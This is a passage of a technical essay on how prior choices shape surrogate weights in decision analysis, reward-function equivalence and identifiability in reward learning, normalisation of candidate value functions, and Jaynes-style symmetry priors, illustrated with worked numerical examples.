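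Roberts and Goodwin changed only that step, giving the top criterion a rating of 100, drawing the other ratings uniformly between 0 and 100, and dividing each by the total. They ran 10,000 trials for each of 25 problem sizes, pairing 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 criteria with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 options. This time the centroid weights did worse than both the rank order distribution and the rank sum weights. With ten criteria and ten options, the hit rate was 75.0% for centroid weights and 87.6% for each of the other two.

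Danielson and Ekenberg (2017), in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, ran both kinds of simulation side by side, with two million simulated decisions. They say that Barron and Barrett's distribution has $N-1$ degrees of freedom, because the last weight follows from the others, and that the ratings have $N$. They drew all $N$ ratings uniformly, which is equivalent to fixing the top one at 100 and drawing the others uniformly below it, because rescaling uniform draws so that the largest is 100 leaves the others uniform below 100. The table gives some of their hit rates in per cent. The rank exponent method raises the rank sum weights to a power before making them sum to 1.

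| Surrogate weights | 3 criteria, 3 options: $N-1$ | 3 criteria, 3 options: $N$ | 12 criteria, 12 options: $N-1$ | 12 criteria, 12 options: $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank order centroid | 90.2 | 87.3 | 83.4 | 73.4 |
| Rank exponent | 88.9 | 89.3 | 74.2 | 87.4 |
| Rank reciprocal | 89.5 | 88.3 | 76.8 | 63.1 |
| Sum reciprocal | 89.3 | 89.1 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| Equal weights | 72.9 | 78.3 | 45.7 | 58.7 |

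The choice of distribution hardly matters with three criteria, but with twelve it moves the centroid weights from first place to third and changes their hit rate by ten percentage points. Equal weights, which ignore the ranking, do worst in every column, so the ranking is informative under either prior.

### Why a method wins on its own prior

Kunsch and Ishizaka (2019), in *A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis*, dispute that such comparisons show which formula is best. They found that the formulas' ranking depends entirely on how the experimenter defines the set of true weights, and that centroid weights rank first only under point allocation. Llamazares (2024), in *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights*, cites their explanation that the values computed from a centroid have the smallest average squared distance from the true values.

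The reason is a short calculation. If $c$ is a set of surrogate weights and $v$ lists an option's scores, the average squared error in the option's value is

$$E\big[(w\cdot v-c\cdot v)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(w\cdot v)+\big((E[w]-c)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $c$, and the second is zero when $c$ is the mean of the distribution that generated the true weights. Using this mean as the weights also minimises the average loss of value among rules based on the ranking and the scores, because an option's expected true value given only the ranking is $E[w]\cdot v$. Centroid weights are the mean of Barron and Barrett's distribution, and rank order distribution weights are the mean of Roberts and Goodwin's. Each pair of authors could therefore have predicted without a simulation which formula would lose the least value.

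The argument does not strictly cover hit rates, because a hit rate counts a near miss as heavily as a serious mistake. In practice the two measures usually agree. They would disagree if one option were slightly better under most weights and much worse under the rest.

Both pairs of authors justified their priors by the principle of indifference, but the priors differed because one pair applied the principle to weights and the other to ratings. According to Roberts and Goodwin, Barron and Barrett argued that no weight is more likely than another. Roberts and Goodwin knew of no empirical evidence that ratings are uniformly distributed, but defended the assumption as reasonable in the absence of other information.

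### How much the wrong prior costs

The simulations are more useful for measuring how much value is lost by using the wrong prior. Roberts and Goodwin recorded the average difference in true value, on a scale of 0 to 100, between the best option and the one picked using the surrogate weights. With ten criteria and ten options, the difference was 0.97 points for the centroid weights and 0.24 for the rank order distribution weights. With two criteria and ten options, the differences were 1.11 and 0.93. The wrong prior often changes which option is picked, but mostly when the options have nearly equal value.

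The exception is a problem with four criteria and only two options, where centroid weights lost 3.11 points on average and rank order distribution weights lost 0.97. On each criterion, one option scores 100 and the other 0. In one problem out of eight, one option wins on the most important criterion and the other wins on the remaining three. Centroid weights then favour the first option because they give the top criterion 0.521 of the total weight, while rank order distribution weights give it 0.418 and favour the second.

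Under Roberts and Goodwin's distribution, the top criterion outweighs the other three together only if three uniform draws between 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, which has probability 1/6. Choosing by the centroid weights is therefore wrong in five out of six such problems, with an average loss of $58.2-41.8=16.4$ points. Averaged over all problems, the loss is about 2 points, nearly the whole difference between the two methods. Under Barron and Barrett's distribution, the top criterion would outweigh the rest half the time.

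In this case rank sum weights lost only 0.39 points, which seems to contradict the claim that the mean of the distribution loses least. But rank sum weights produce ties in some problems, because $0.4+0.1=0.3+0.2$. If the simulation counted these ties as correct, rank sum weights should have a hit rate of 97.9%, close to the 97.7% that Roberts and Goodwin report.

The average losses are small partly because the simulated scores are independent, so an option is often good on several important criteria at once. When one option is best on the top criterion and another is best on everything else, the prior decides the choice and the possible loss is larger. Danielson and Ekenberg tried other distributions of scores and found no significant differences, but they compared hit rates averaged over many random problems rather than examining this kind of conflict.

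### Compromises and real people

Danielson and Ekenberg recommend sum reciprocal weights because these do reasonably well under both distributions. Averaged over the two, the rank exponent method has a slightly higher mean hit rate (82.9% against 82.8%). Sum reciprocal weights rank first only after they subtract a measure of how much each method's results differ between the distributions. This measure is 2.2 for sum reciprocal weights, 8.5 for rank exponent weights and 6.4 for centroid weights. Subtracting it is a sensible precaution for an analyst who doesn't know how a person thinks about weights. The average still counts the two distributions equally, though, and including a third, such as the one that is flat in the ratios of neighbouring weights, would change it.

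The condition for weights to fit a ranking can also vary. Llamazares calculates centroids for several stricter conditions, originally for elections in which voters rank candidates and each rank earns points. If $w_1\ge 2w_2\ge 3w_3$, for example, the centroid for three criteria is 0.737, 0.202 and 0.061. If every weight must instead exceed some minimum, on the grounds that people drop criteria they hardly care about, the centroid moves towards equal weights. When the right minimum is unknown, Llamazares suggests averaging over all possible minimums, which gives 0.472, 0.306 and 0.222. This average is uniform over the minimum, so it introduces another flat prior.

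Evidence about real people could replace some of these assumptions. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (Burk and Nehring, 2023) compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited in practice. Sum reciprocal weights were the closest on average by all four measures. A formula that makes each weight 0.716 times the previous one did about as well. For three criteria it gives 0.449, 0.321 and 0.230, which is more even than any set of weights in the first table. These results favour moderate weights over the steep ones that a flat prior on weights implies.

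However, elicited weights are not a neutral standard. Roberts and Goodwin cite 1997 experiments by Doyle, Green and Bottomley in which point allocation and direct rating produced different profiles of weights. They suggest that people may form their weights partly in response to the questions, or that some procedures distort weights people already have. If procedures distort existing weights, the right prior is the distribution of weights before anyone asks. If people form their weights in response to the questions, an analyst who chooses between weights and ratings helps determine the person's weights. Roberts and Goodwin would let the analyst choose the formula according to how a given person seems to think about importance. This resembles Huemer's advice to make the prior flat over whichever variable explains the others, and it likewise requires knowledge that a ranking doesn't supply.

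Asking for slightly more than a ranking reduces the problem. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016) let the simulated person also state whether each criterion was as important as the next, or slightly, clearly or much more important. They adapted the centroid formula to use these answers. With twelve criteria and twelve options, the adapted formula's hit rate was 83.7% when the true weights came from the flat distribution and 79.9% when they came from ratings. With the ranking alone, the rates were 83.4% and 73.4%.

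## Reward functions that differ only in form

Rescaling a decision analyst's weights doesn't change any choice, and reward functions in sequential problems allow many more changes that leave choices the same. Two reward functions can look quite different and still rank every policy in the same order, so for someone who only wants to act well they are the same candidate. A prior over the written forms gives a candidate more weight when its equivalent forms occupy more of the parameter space.

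An *equivalence class* is a set of reward functions that no data or decision of a given kind can distinguish. Which reward functions are in the same class therefore depends on the kind of data or decision.

### Scaling, shifting, shaping and redistribution

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every expected return by that constant and does not change the ranking of policies. If the process never ends, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step adds $c/(1-g)$ to every return, where $g$ is the discount factor. If the process can end, adding a positive constant makes continuing more attractive.

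*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999, is less obvious. It replaces the reward $R(s,a,s')$ for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+g\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The *potential* $\Phi$ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so over an infinite sequence of steps only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The policy does not affect the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

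Suppose a person can be at home or at the seaside, can stay or travel at every step, and discounts future rewards by $g=0.9$ per step. One candidate reward function gives 1 for every step that ends at the seaside. A second is the first shaped with a potential of 0 at home and 10 at the seaside.

| Step | Original reward | $0.9\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
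| Home to seaside | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Seaside to seaside | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Seaside to home | 0 | −10 | −10 |

For someone starting at home, going to the seaside and staying there is worth 10 under both rewards, and travelling back and forth at every step is worth 5.26. For someone starting at the seaside, every plan is worth 10 less under the shaped reward. The original reward describes someone who enjoys being at the seaside, while the shaped one describes someone who enjoys arriving, hates leaving and gets nothing from the stay. These are quite different descriptions of a person, but the same behaviour is best under both. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that adding a constant $c$ to the reward is itself a case of shaping, with a potential of $c/(g-1)$ in every state.

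When chance affects where an action leads, a reward can also change by *redistribution over successor states*, which moves reward between the action's possible results while keeping their average the same. If a train is late half the time, a candidate that gives 10 for arriving on time and −10 for arriving late values boarding the same as one that gives 0 in both cases. Rewards for impossible steps can take any value. Two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment if and only if they differ only by positive scaling, shaping and redistribution. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from this theorem, which is by Skalse and Abate.

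Reward functions that are equivalent in one environment can differ in another. If the trains improve and run on time nine times out of ten, boarding has an expected reward of 8 under one of the two candidates and still 0 under the other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed, the true reward can be redistributed across successor states so that its expected value stays the same in the old environment but takes any chosen value in the new one. This applies only to rewards that depend on the successor state, since a reward that depends on the state and action alone cannot be redistributed in this way.

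Equivalence classes grow further if only the best policy matters. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Going to A is best under both orderings, but if A later becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, the user's last choice.

### What demonstrations and comparisons reveal

Even with unlimited data, an observer can't distinguish between rewards that would have produced the same data. This is called *partial identifiability*, and it means that a learner's relative probabilities for such rewards stay as its prior set them. Skalse and colleagues derived the exact equivalence class for many kinds of data, assuming the learner has the right model of how people choose and knows the consistency constant $\beta$. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of steps from a starting state, and a *fragment* is any finite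 stretch of one.

| Unlimited data on | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy, including all ties | Any that keep the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps |
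| Errorless comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps; positive scaling, and in some environments any change that keeps zero and the order of rewards |
| Errorless choices between lotteries over trajectories | As for Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories, plus positive scaling |

The result for Boltzmann policies follows from their formula, in which the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is $\beta$ times the difference between their expected returns. The learner can therefore infer how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state itself is. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the same result by showing that the policy determines each action's shortfall from the best action, and that these shortfalls determine the policy.

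Comparisons of fragments can distinguish reward functions that demonstrations can't, because fragments can begin in different places. If the person always starts at home, no demonstration separates the two seaside candidates. Suppose the person instead compares a step spent staying at the seaside with one spent staying at home, judging each step by itself. With $\beta=1$, someone who enjoys being at the seaside picks the seaside step 73% of the time, while someone who only enjoys arriving picks it half the time.

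Errorless answers reveal only how a person orders the options, but under the Boltzmann model the frequency of errors also shows how far apart two options are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times. The arguments for that form don't establish that people follow it. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from axioms, one of which makes the relative odds of two actions independent of what else is available. The proof needs at least three actions, and Pitis presents the axioms as rules for designing agents rather than as a description of human choice. If real errors follow some other curve, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model will infer the wrong distances between options.

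### The size of rewards and the consistency of people

The table's most precise entries depend on the assumption that $\beta$ is known. The Boltzmann formula contains only the product $\beta r$, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all choice probabilities the same. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this as being unable to distinguish a highly rational agent in a low-stakes game from a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game. The same problem affects the comparisons used to train language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual model sets $\beta$ to 1, and estimating $\beta$ requires a calibration reward whose values the experimenter already knows.

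A convention can separate $\beta$ from the reward weights $w_i$. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Any set of products $b_i=\beta w_i$ then has a unique split, with $\beta$ equal to the sum of the $b_i$ and $w_i=b_i/\beta$. The split can be computed if the compared options differ in enough independent ways to determine every product. The convention makes the split unique by defining the unit of reward, not by measuring how strongly a person feels.

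It also leaves two natural places to put a flat prior. One programmer may make the prior flat in the weights and, separately, in $\beta$ between 0 and some maximum. The probability that $\beta$ exceeds half its maximum is then 1/2. Another may put a flat prior on the products $b_i$, with the same maximum for their sum. Halving all $k$ products shrinks the volume by a factor of $2^k$, so the probability that $\beta$ exceeds half its maximum is now $1-2^{-k}$, which is 0.75 for two criteria and 0.999 for ten. The second programmer has implicitly assumed that the person is very consistent.

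### Why a flat prior favours some classes

If scale is irrelevant, all that matters about a list of $d$ feature weights is its direction from the origin. Let the prior be flat in the cube where every weight lies between −1 and 1. A narrow cone of directions contains a volume proportional to $\rho^d$, where $\rho$ is the distance from the origin to the surface of the cube in that direction. Along an axis, where a single feature matters, $\rho=1$. Towards a corner, where all features matter equally, $\rho=\sqrt d$. The density of directions is therefore

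$$(\sqrt d)^d=d^{d/2}$$

times as high towards a corner as along an axis. The ratio is 2 in two dimensions, about 5.2 in three and 100,000 in ten.

The effect is modest with two features. The probability that one weight is at least 2.4 times the size of the other is 0.42 under a flat prior in the square, against 0.50 if all directions are equally likely. With ten features, a flat prior in the cube is a strong assumption that people care about many things at once, which may be true but which nobody who writes down a flat prior has argued for.

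A flat prior inside a ball and a prior that gives each weight an independent Gaussian with the same spread both treat all directions alike. Both priors depend on the units of the features. If the assistant records prices in cents instead of euros, the weight on price must be a hundred times smaller to describe the same person, and the ball becomes a very thin ellipsoid. Rotations leave areas on a sphere unchanged, but it isn't clear what it would mean to rotate a concern for speed into a concern for price.

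The cube is sometimes the more even of the two shapes. Suppose there are three options with a separate reward for each. If scale and added constants are ignored, the only meaningful number left is the position $m$ of the middle option on a scale from the worst (0) to the best (1). A person who maximises expected value is indifferent between the middle option and a gamble that gives the best one with probability $m$ and the worst otherwise. If the three rewards are independent and uniform, as in the cube, $m$ is uniform as well, because the middle draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two. If they are independent Gaussians with equal spread, which give $m$ the same distribution as the ball does, the density of $m$ is a third higher at 1/2 than at 0 or 1.

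### Restricting a prior to normalised candidates

An obvious response is to remove the duplicates by keeping only one member of each class. Suppose the assistant starts with a weight $a$ on speed and a weight $b$ on cheapness, with a flat prior on the square where both lie between 0 and 1. The programmer then keeps only the pairs with $a+b=1$. These pairs form a line, which has zero area and therefore zero probability, so the programmer can't condition on it by dividing one probability by another. The programmer can instead keep the pairs that nearly satisfy the condition and shrink the tolerance towards zero, but the resulting prior depends on how nearness is defined.

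| How the assistant reaches the line | Density in $w$, the share of speed | Probability that speed has over four times the weight of price |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pairs whose sum is within 0.001 of 1 | constant | 0.20 |
| Keep pairs where $b$ is within 0.1% of $1-a$ | proportional to $1-w$ | 0.04 |
| Divide every pair by its sum | highest at $w=0.5$ | 0.125 |

The absolute tolerance keeps a strip of constant width around the line, while the percentage tolerance keeps one that narrows as $a$ approaches 1. Making either tolerance a thousand times smaller does not bring the two answers closer together. Dividing by the sum, as Roberts and Goodwin did to turn ratings into weights, keeps every pair and moves it along its ray.

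This is the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, named after the mathematicians Émile Borel and Andrey Kolmogorov. Its usual form concerns a point drawn uniformly from the surface of a globe. If the point lies in a very thin band around the equator, all longitudes are equally likely. If it lies in a very thin wedge around a meridian, it is more likely to be near the equator, where the wedge is wide, than near a pole. The probability that it lies within 45 degrees of the equator is 0.71, although those latitudes make up only half the meridian. Yet a rotation of the globe carries the equator onto a full circle through the poles.

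*The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), a history of Kolmogorov's 1933 book on the foundations of probability, reports that Kolmogorov took the example to show that one can't condition on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero. Borel asked for a realistic account of the measurement that divides the globe into regions of positive probability. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) likewise traces the ambiguity to the choice of the larger sets that shrink towards the event.

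This difficulty does not arise in ordinary learning. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) explains that Bayes' rule for densities conditions on the value of a random variable, and that variable determines the shrinking sets. Conditioning on a reading of 20 degrees, for example, is the limit of conditioning on readings close to 20 degrees. But the programmer sets the sum of the traveller's weights to 1 by convention rather than measuring it, so no instrument determines which weights with sums close to 1 to include. A programmer can avoid the paradox by stating a prior directly on the normalised candidates, but then has to choose coordinates for them.

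### Standard representatives

Shaping makes it hard to see whether two learned rewards agree, so researchers have devised ways to replace each reward by a standard member of its class. Gleave and colleagues call theirs *EPIC*, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first computes

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+E\big[g\,R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-g\,R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from a chosen distribution over states and $A$ is a draw from a chosen distribution over actions. Any potential added to $R$ cancels. With equal chances for home and seaside, both seaside candidates turn into the same function, which gives 0.5 for a step that ends at the seaside and −0.5 for a step that ends at home. EPIC then measures the correlation $\rho$ between two such representatives over a chosen set of steps and takes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ as their distance, which removes scale.

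The user chooses all three distributions. If the seaside has a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the common representative gives 0.1 and −0.9. In their experiments, Gleave and colleagues found that the distances varied little with the distribution over steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps outside their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate.

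*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances. Each one removes shaping and redistribution from both rewards, divides each result by a measure of its size, and measures the distance between them. One way to remove shaping and redistribution is to fix a policy and subtract from each step the return expected from following that policy from there. In the seaside example, a policy that chooses at random gives 0.5 and −0.5 again, while a policy that always heads for the seaside gives 0 and −1. Every STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also prove that each distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from acting on one reward when the other is true, as a share of the range of possible returns.

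They conclude that STARC distances are in a sense unique, because for any two of them there are positive numbers $\ell$ and $u$ such that one distance always lies between $\ell$ and $u$ times the other. This is a strong result for judging when a learned reward is close enough to the truth. But a prior depends on volumes, and constant factors in distance compound with every dimension, so the flat densities that two such distances define in $k$ dimensions can differ by a factor of up to $(u/\ell)^k$. In the example of the cube and the ball, the largest weight and the ordinary length of a list of weights differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt d$, which led to a ratio of $d^{d/2}$ between densities.

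The constants also matter in practice. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and measured how well each distance correlated with the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measures size in the same way. Changing only how the STARC distance measured size and difference raised its correlation to 0.873. A similar change to EPIC lowered its correlation to 0.052. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimated distance to the exact opposite reward was 1.71. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues suggest that sampling noise accumulated because their estimate adds up absolute values.

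### Scaling candidates before averaging

A learner that acts on an average of candidate reward functions must pick one representative from each class. The choice of scale affects the result, but the choice of shaping and redistribution does not, because averaging shaped rewards gives a shaped version of the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of two moral theories, one stated in "utils" and the other in "micro-utils". A simple average would give undue weight to the theory stated in micro-utils, because its smaller unit produces larger numbers.

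Suppose an assistant is planning someone's evening. It has credence 0.48 that the person values only the concert, $R_1=(1,0,0,0)$, and 0.52 that they value only the film, which has two showings, $R_2=(0,1,1,0)$. Both reward functions already range from 0 to 1, but their standard deviations over the four options are 0.433 and 0.5. Dividing each function by its standard deviation changes the option with the highest expected reward from the film to the concert.

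| Option | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Average, equal ranges | Average, equal standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
| Film at six | 0 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Film at eight | 0 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Evening at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophical article on decisions under moral uncertainty, defends scaling theories by their standard deviation to give equal influence to theories with equal credence. In one example, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose values are bounded at ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the theories are instead scaled to have equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie then must not lie to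 a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%. Equal ranges favour theories that sort almost all options into two extreme groups, because the range ignores everything between the extremes.

The article also offers a geometric argument. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on the average, so a theory's influence can be measured by its distance from the nearest such theory. With ordinary Euclidean distance, this measure is proportional to the standard deviation. If distance is the largest difference on any single option, the measure is half the range, and if distance is the sum of the differences, the measure is proportional to the mean deviation from the median. The article acknowledges that Euclidean distance is not obviously correct. It also gives a separate argument from voting power, based on how much a theory gains,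 by its own valuation, from a tiny increase in its credence. Equalising that gain again requires equal variances. Counting only how often the increase would change the decision leads to another scale, the average difference between two options.

The argument for using the range concerns duplicate options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay that grew out of joint work with the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, points out that removing a copy of an option never changes the range but can change the standard deviation. The two showings of the film are such copies. Without the eight o'clock showing, both candidates have a standard deviation of 0.471 and the film wins under either method. Adding that showing changes the standard deviation method's choice to the concert, and it is hard to see why a second showing of the film should do that.

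The essay finds a related fault in standard deviations, which can change when the agent learns irrelevant information. Suppose one candidate's preferences matter only in wet weather and another's only in dry weather, and the agent chooses a plan for each. Now suppose that when it rains, the agent also sees whether the first bus to pass is red or blue, with equal chances, and makes a separate plan for each colour. Neither candidate cares about the colour, but the wet-weather candidate's value under a random plan is now an average over two independent choices. Its standard deviation therefore falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and rescaling raises its influence by 41%. The range doesn't change. The essay's author still sees no deep reason why the worst possible outcome should help set the scale, and says that the joint work found no method that was better in every way.

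A defender of standard deviations can answer the objection about duplicates by giving the two showings, between them, the weight that a single showing would have had. The standard deviations are then equal and the film wins. The article does require a measure over options, and proposes using the agent's most basic prior probabilities. It also recommends scaling over all the decisions that the agent might face, because scaling within each decision can lead the agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Averaging value functions this way therefore requires a second prior, over options, and someone has to decide which options count as copies.

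A commenter on the essay proposed a different anchor, making one dollar worth the same under every candidate. The commenter later withdrew the idea for moral uncertainty but still thought it sensible for learning a person's values, despite the risk of strange results for candidates that put little weight on money. For the travel assistant, this anchor means dividing each candidate by its weight on cheapness, which gives $t\cdot\text{speed}+\text{cheapness}$, with $t=w/(1-w)$. If $w$ is flat between 0 and 1, the mean of $t$ is infinite, because $t$ becomes enormous for candidates that put almost no weight on cheapness. Cutting $w$ off at 0.99 lowers the mean to 3.65, which is still high enough that the assistant books the fast train over the one that scores 0.72 on both criteria. If it averages the same candidates with weights that sum to 1, speed gets a weight of just under a half, and it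 books the other train.

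## Priors derived from symmetry

Applying the principle of indifference to the possibilities within one problem gives an answer that depends on how they are labelled. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) proposed comparing whole problems instead, so that someone who has the same information in two problems should assign the same prior probabilities in both. Complete ignorance about a quantity then means that certain changes to the problem, such as a change of units, make no difference to what one knows. This is the method of *transformation groups*, where a group is a set of changes that can be combined and undone.

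### Levels and spreads

Suppose a person rates a café after every visit, on a numerical scale with no top or bottom. The ratings scatter around a level $\mu$, which represents how much the person likes the café, and $\sigma$ measures their spread. Deriving a prior for $\mu$ takes four steps.

1. Name a change. A second analyst adds a number $b$ to every rating, so the level becomes $\mu+b$.
2. Convert the prior. If $f$ is the first analyst's density and $g$ the second's, the change-of-variables rule gives $g(\mu+b)=f(\mu)$.
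3. Require the prior to stay the same. If neither analyst knows where the scale starts, they face the same problem, so $g=f$.
4. Solve. Since $f(\mu+b)=f(\mu)$ for every $b$, the density is constant.

For the spread, the second analyst multiplies every rating by a positive number $a$. The rule now gives $g(a\sigma)=f(\sigma)/a$, and setting $g=f$ and $\sigma=1$ gives $f(a)=f(1)/a$. The density is therefore proportional to $1/\sigma$, which is flat in $\log\sigma$.

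The second step holds regardless of what the analysts know, because it only keeps probabilities the same under relabelling. The third step introduces the assumption about ignorance.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already recommended $1/\sigma$ for quantities known to be positive. Jaynes objected that being positive is not enough, because one can relabel the level $\mu$ by a positive number $\alpha$ with $\mu=\alpha-1/\alpha$, and the flat prior on $\mu$ then becomes $1+1/\alpha^2$ instead of $1/\alpha$. The rule also requires that a change of units multiply the quantity, so it is narrower than the one van Fraassen tested, which took the logarithm of any positive quantity.

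### Left and right Haar measure

Both results are examples of *Haar measure*, which assigns sizes to sets of changes so that a set keeps its size when every change in it is combined with the same further change. For shifts, the size of an interval is its length, and for rescalings it is its length on a logarithmic scale.

When a group contains both shifts and rescalings, their order matters. Doubling 3 and then adding 1 gives 7, while adding 1 first and then doubling gives 8. Two ways of measuring the size of a set of transformations can therefore differ. The *left* Haar measure of a set stays the same when one further transformation is applied after every transformation in the set, and the *right* Haar measure stays the same when it is applied before them.

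To turn this into a prior, we match each pair $(\mu,\sigma)$ with the change "multiply by $\sigma$, then add $\mu$", which converts a standard rater with level 0 and spread 1 into this one. If we multiply by $a$ and add $b$ after this change, the pair becomes $(a\mu+b,\,a\sigma)$. Areas scale by $a^2$, so the invariant density is $1/\sigma^2$. If we multiply by $a$ and add $b$ before it, the pair becomes $(\mu+b\sigma,\,a\sigma)$. Areas then scale by $a$, so the invariant density is $1/\sigma$.

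Jaynes used a third version, $(\mu+b,\,a\sigma)$, which stretches the ratings around their own level and also leads to $1/\sigma$. "Ignorance of origin and scale" describes both this version and an ordinary change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the change of units multiplies the level as well as the spread, which leads to $1/\sigma^2$.

The difference is large when there are few data. Suppose the person has given two ratings, drawn from a normal distribution. The probability that the true level lies between them is 0.50 under $1/\sigma$ and 0.71 under $1/\sigma^2$. In repeated sampling, two such ratings fall on opposite sides of the true level exactly half the time, which favours $1/\sigma$ for this question.

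### Symmetries of rewards

The same steps apply to a list of rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$, one for each outcome. The resulting prior depends on which changes the learner treats as leaving the problem the same.

| Change that leaves the problem the same | Resulting condition on the prior density $f$ |
|---|---|
| Swapping outcomes that are on a par | $f$ stays the same when the rewards trade places |
| Adding one constant to all rewards | $f$ is constant along each such shift |
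| Multiplying all rewards by $a>0$ | $f(ar)=f(r)/a^N$ |
| Adding a separate constant to each reward | $f$ is constant everywhere |
| Separate constants and multiplication together | no density satisfies both |

The first three changes are easy to defend. The outcomes might be three films about which the learner knows nothing, and the zero and unit of a reward function don't affect choices. Together, however, these changes determine little that a decision-maker needs. Describe the rewards of three films by the lowest reward, the range $s$ from lowest to highest and, as in the comparison of the cube and the ball, the position $m$ of the middle one within that range. The three symmetries then require a density of the form

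$$\frac{k(m)}{s^2},$$

where $k$ can be any non-negative function. This fixes the prior for the lowest reward and the range, which don't affect choices, and leaves it open for $m$, which does. With $N$ outcomes, $N-2$ such positions remain open. Jaynes noted the general fact that a group with fewer parameters than the problem leaves the prior partly undetermined.

If we also require the prior to stay the same when a separate constant is added to each reward, we get the improper prior $P(R)=1$, which Ramachandran and Amir suggested for the completely agnostic case. But adding these constants can turn someone's least favourite film into their favourite, so this requirement is a strong claim about what the learner doesn't know. It also conflicts with invariance under rescaling, which requires $f(ar)=f(r)/a^N$, because no nonzero constant density satisfies that equation.

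The travel assistant has only one unknown, so a single symmetry can settle its prior. Suppose it records time and price in arbitrary units. Switching from euros to cents multiplies the ratio of weights $t=w/(1-w)$ by a constant, so ignorance of the units requires a density of $1/t$. In the coordinate $w$, this is

$$\frac{1}{w(1-w)}.$$

Jaynes arrived at the same formula for an unknown probability of success. He imagined a population whose members hold conflicting beliefs about that probability and all receive one new piece of evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. He argued that if the population is totally confused, the distribution of beliefs should not change. He found the result plausible for a question such as whether an unknown chemical dissolves in water, where one trial nearly determines the answer.

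It is less plausible for travellers, because the formula gives high probability to people who care almost entirely about one criterion. If $w$ ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, the probability that one criterion has at least nine times the weight of the other is 0.52, compared with 0.18 under a flat prior on $w$. The assistant's original scores also ran from 0 for the worst train to 1 for the best, so their units are not arbitrary. One might still accept a symmetry between speed and price, but this implies only that $w$ and $1-w$ have the same density.

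### Why full invariance makes a prior improper

No probability distribution on a scale $s$ stays the same under every rescaling. Doubling $s$ maps the interval from 1 to 2 onto the interval from 2 to 4, then onto the interval from 4 to 8, and so on. A prior with this symmetry must give all of these infinitely many intervals equal weight, so their total weight is either zero or infinite. The same argument, with intervals of equal length, shows that no probability distribution stays the same under every shift.

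Jaynes replied that complete ignorance is an idealisation. No practical problem stays the same when its scale changes from the size of an atom to that of a galaxy, so the symmetry holds only within some range. Restricting the prior to that range makes it proper, but someone has to choose the range. For the traveller, widening the range to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 raises the probability of at least a ninefold difference in weights from 0.52 to 0.76, and widening it further brings that probability as close to 1 as one likes.

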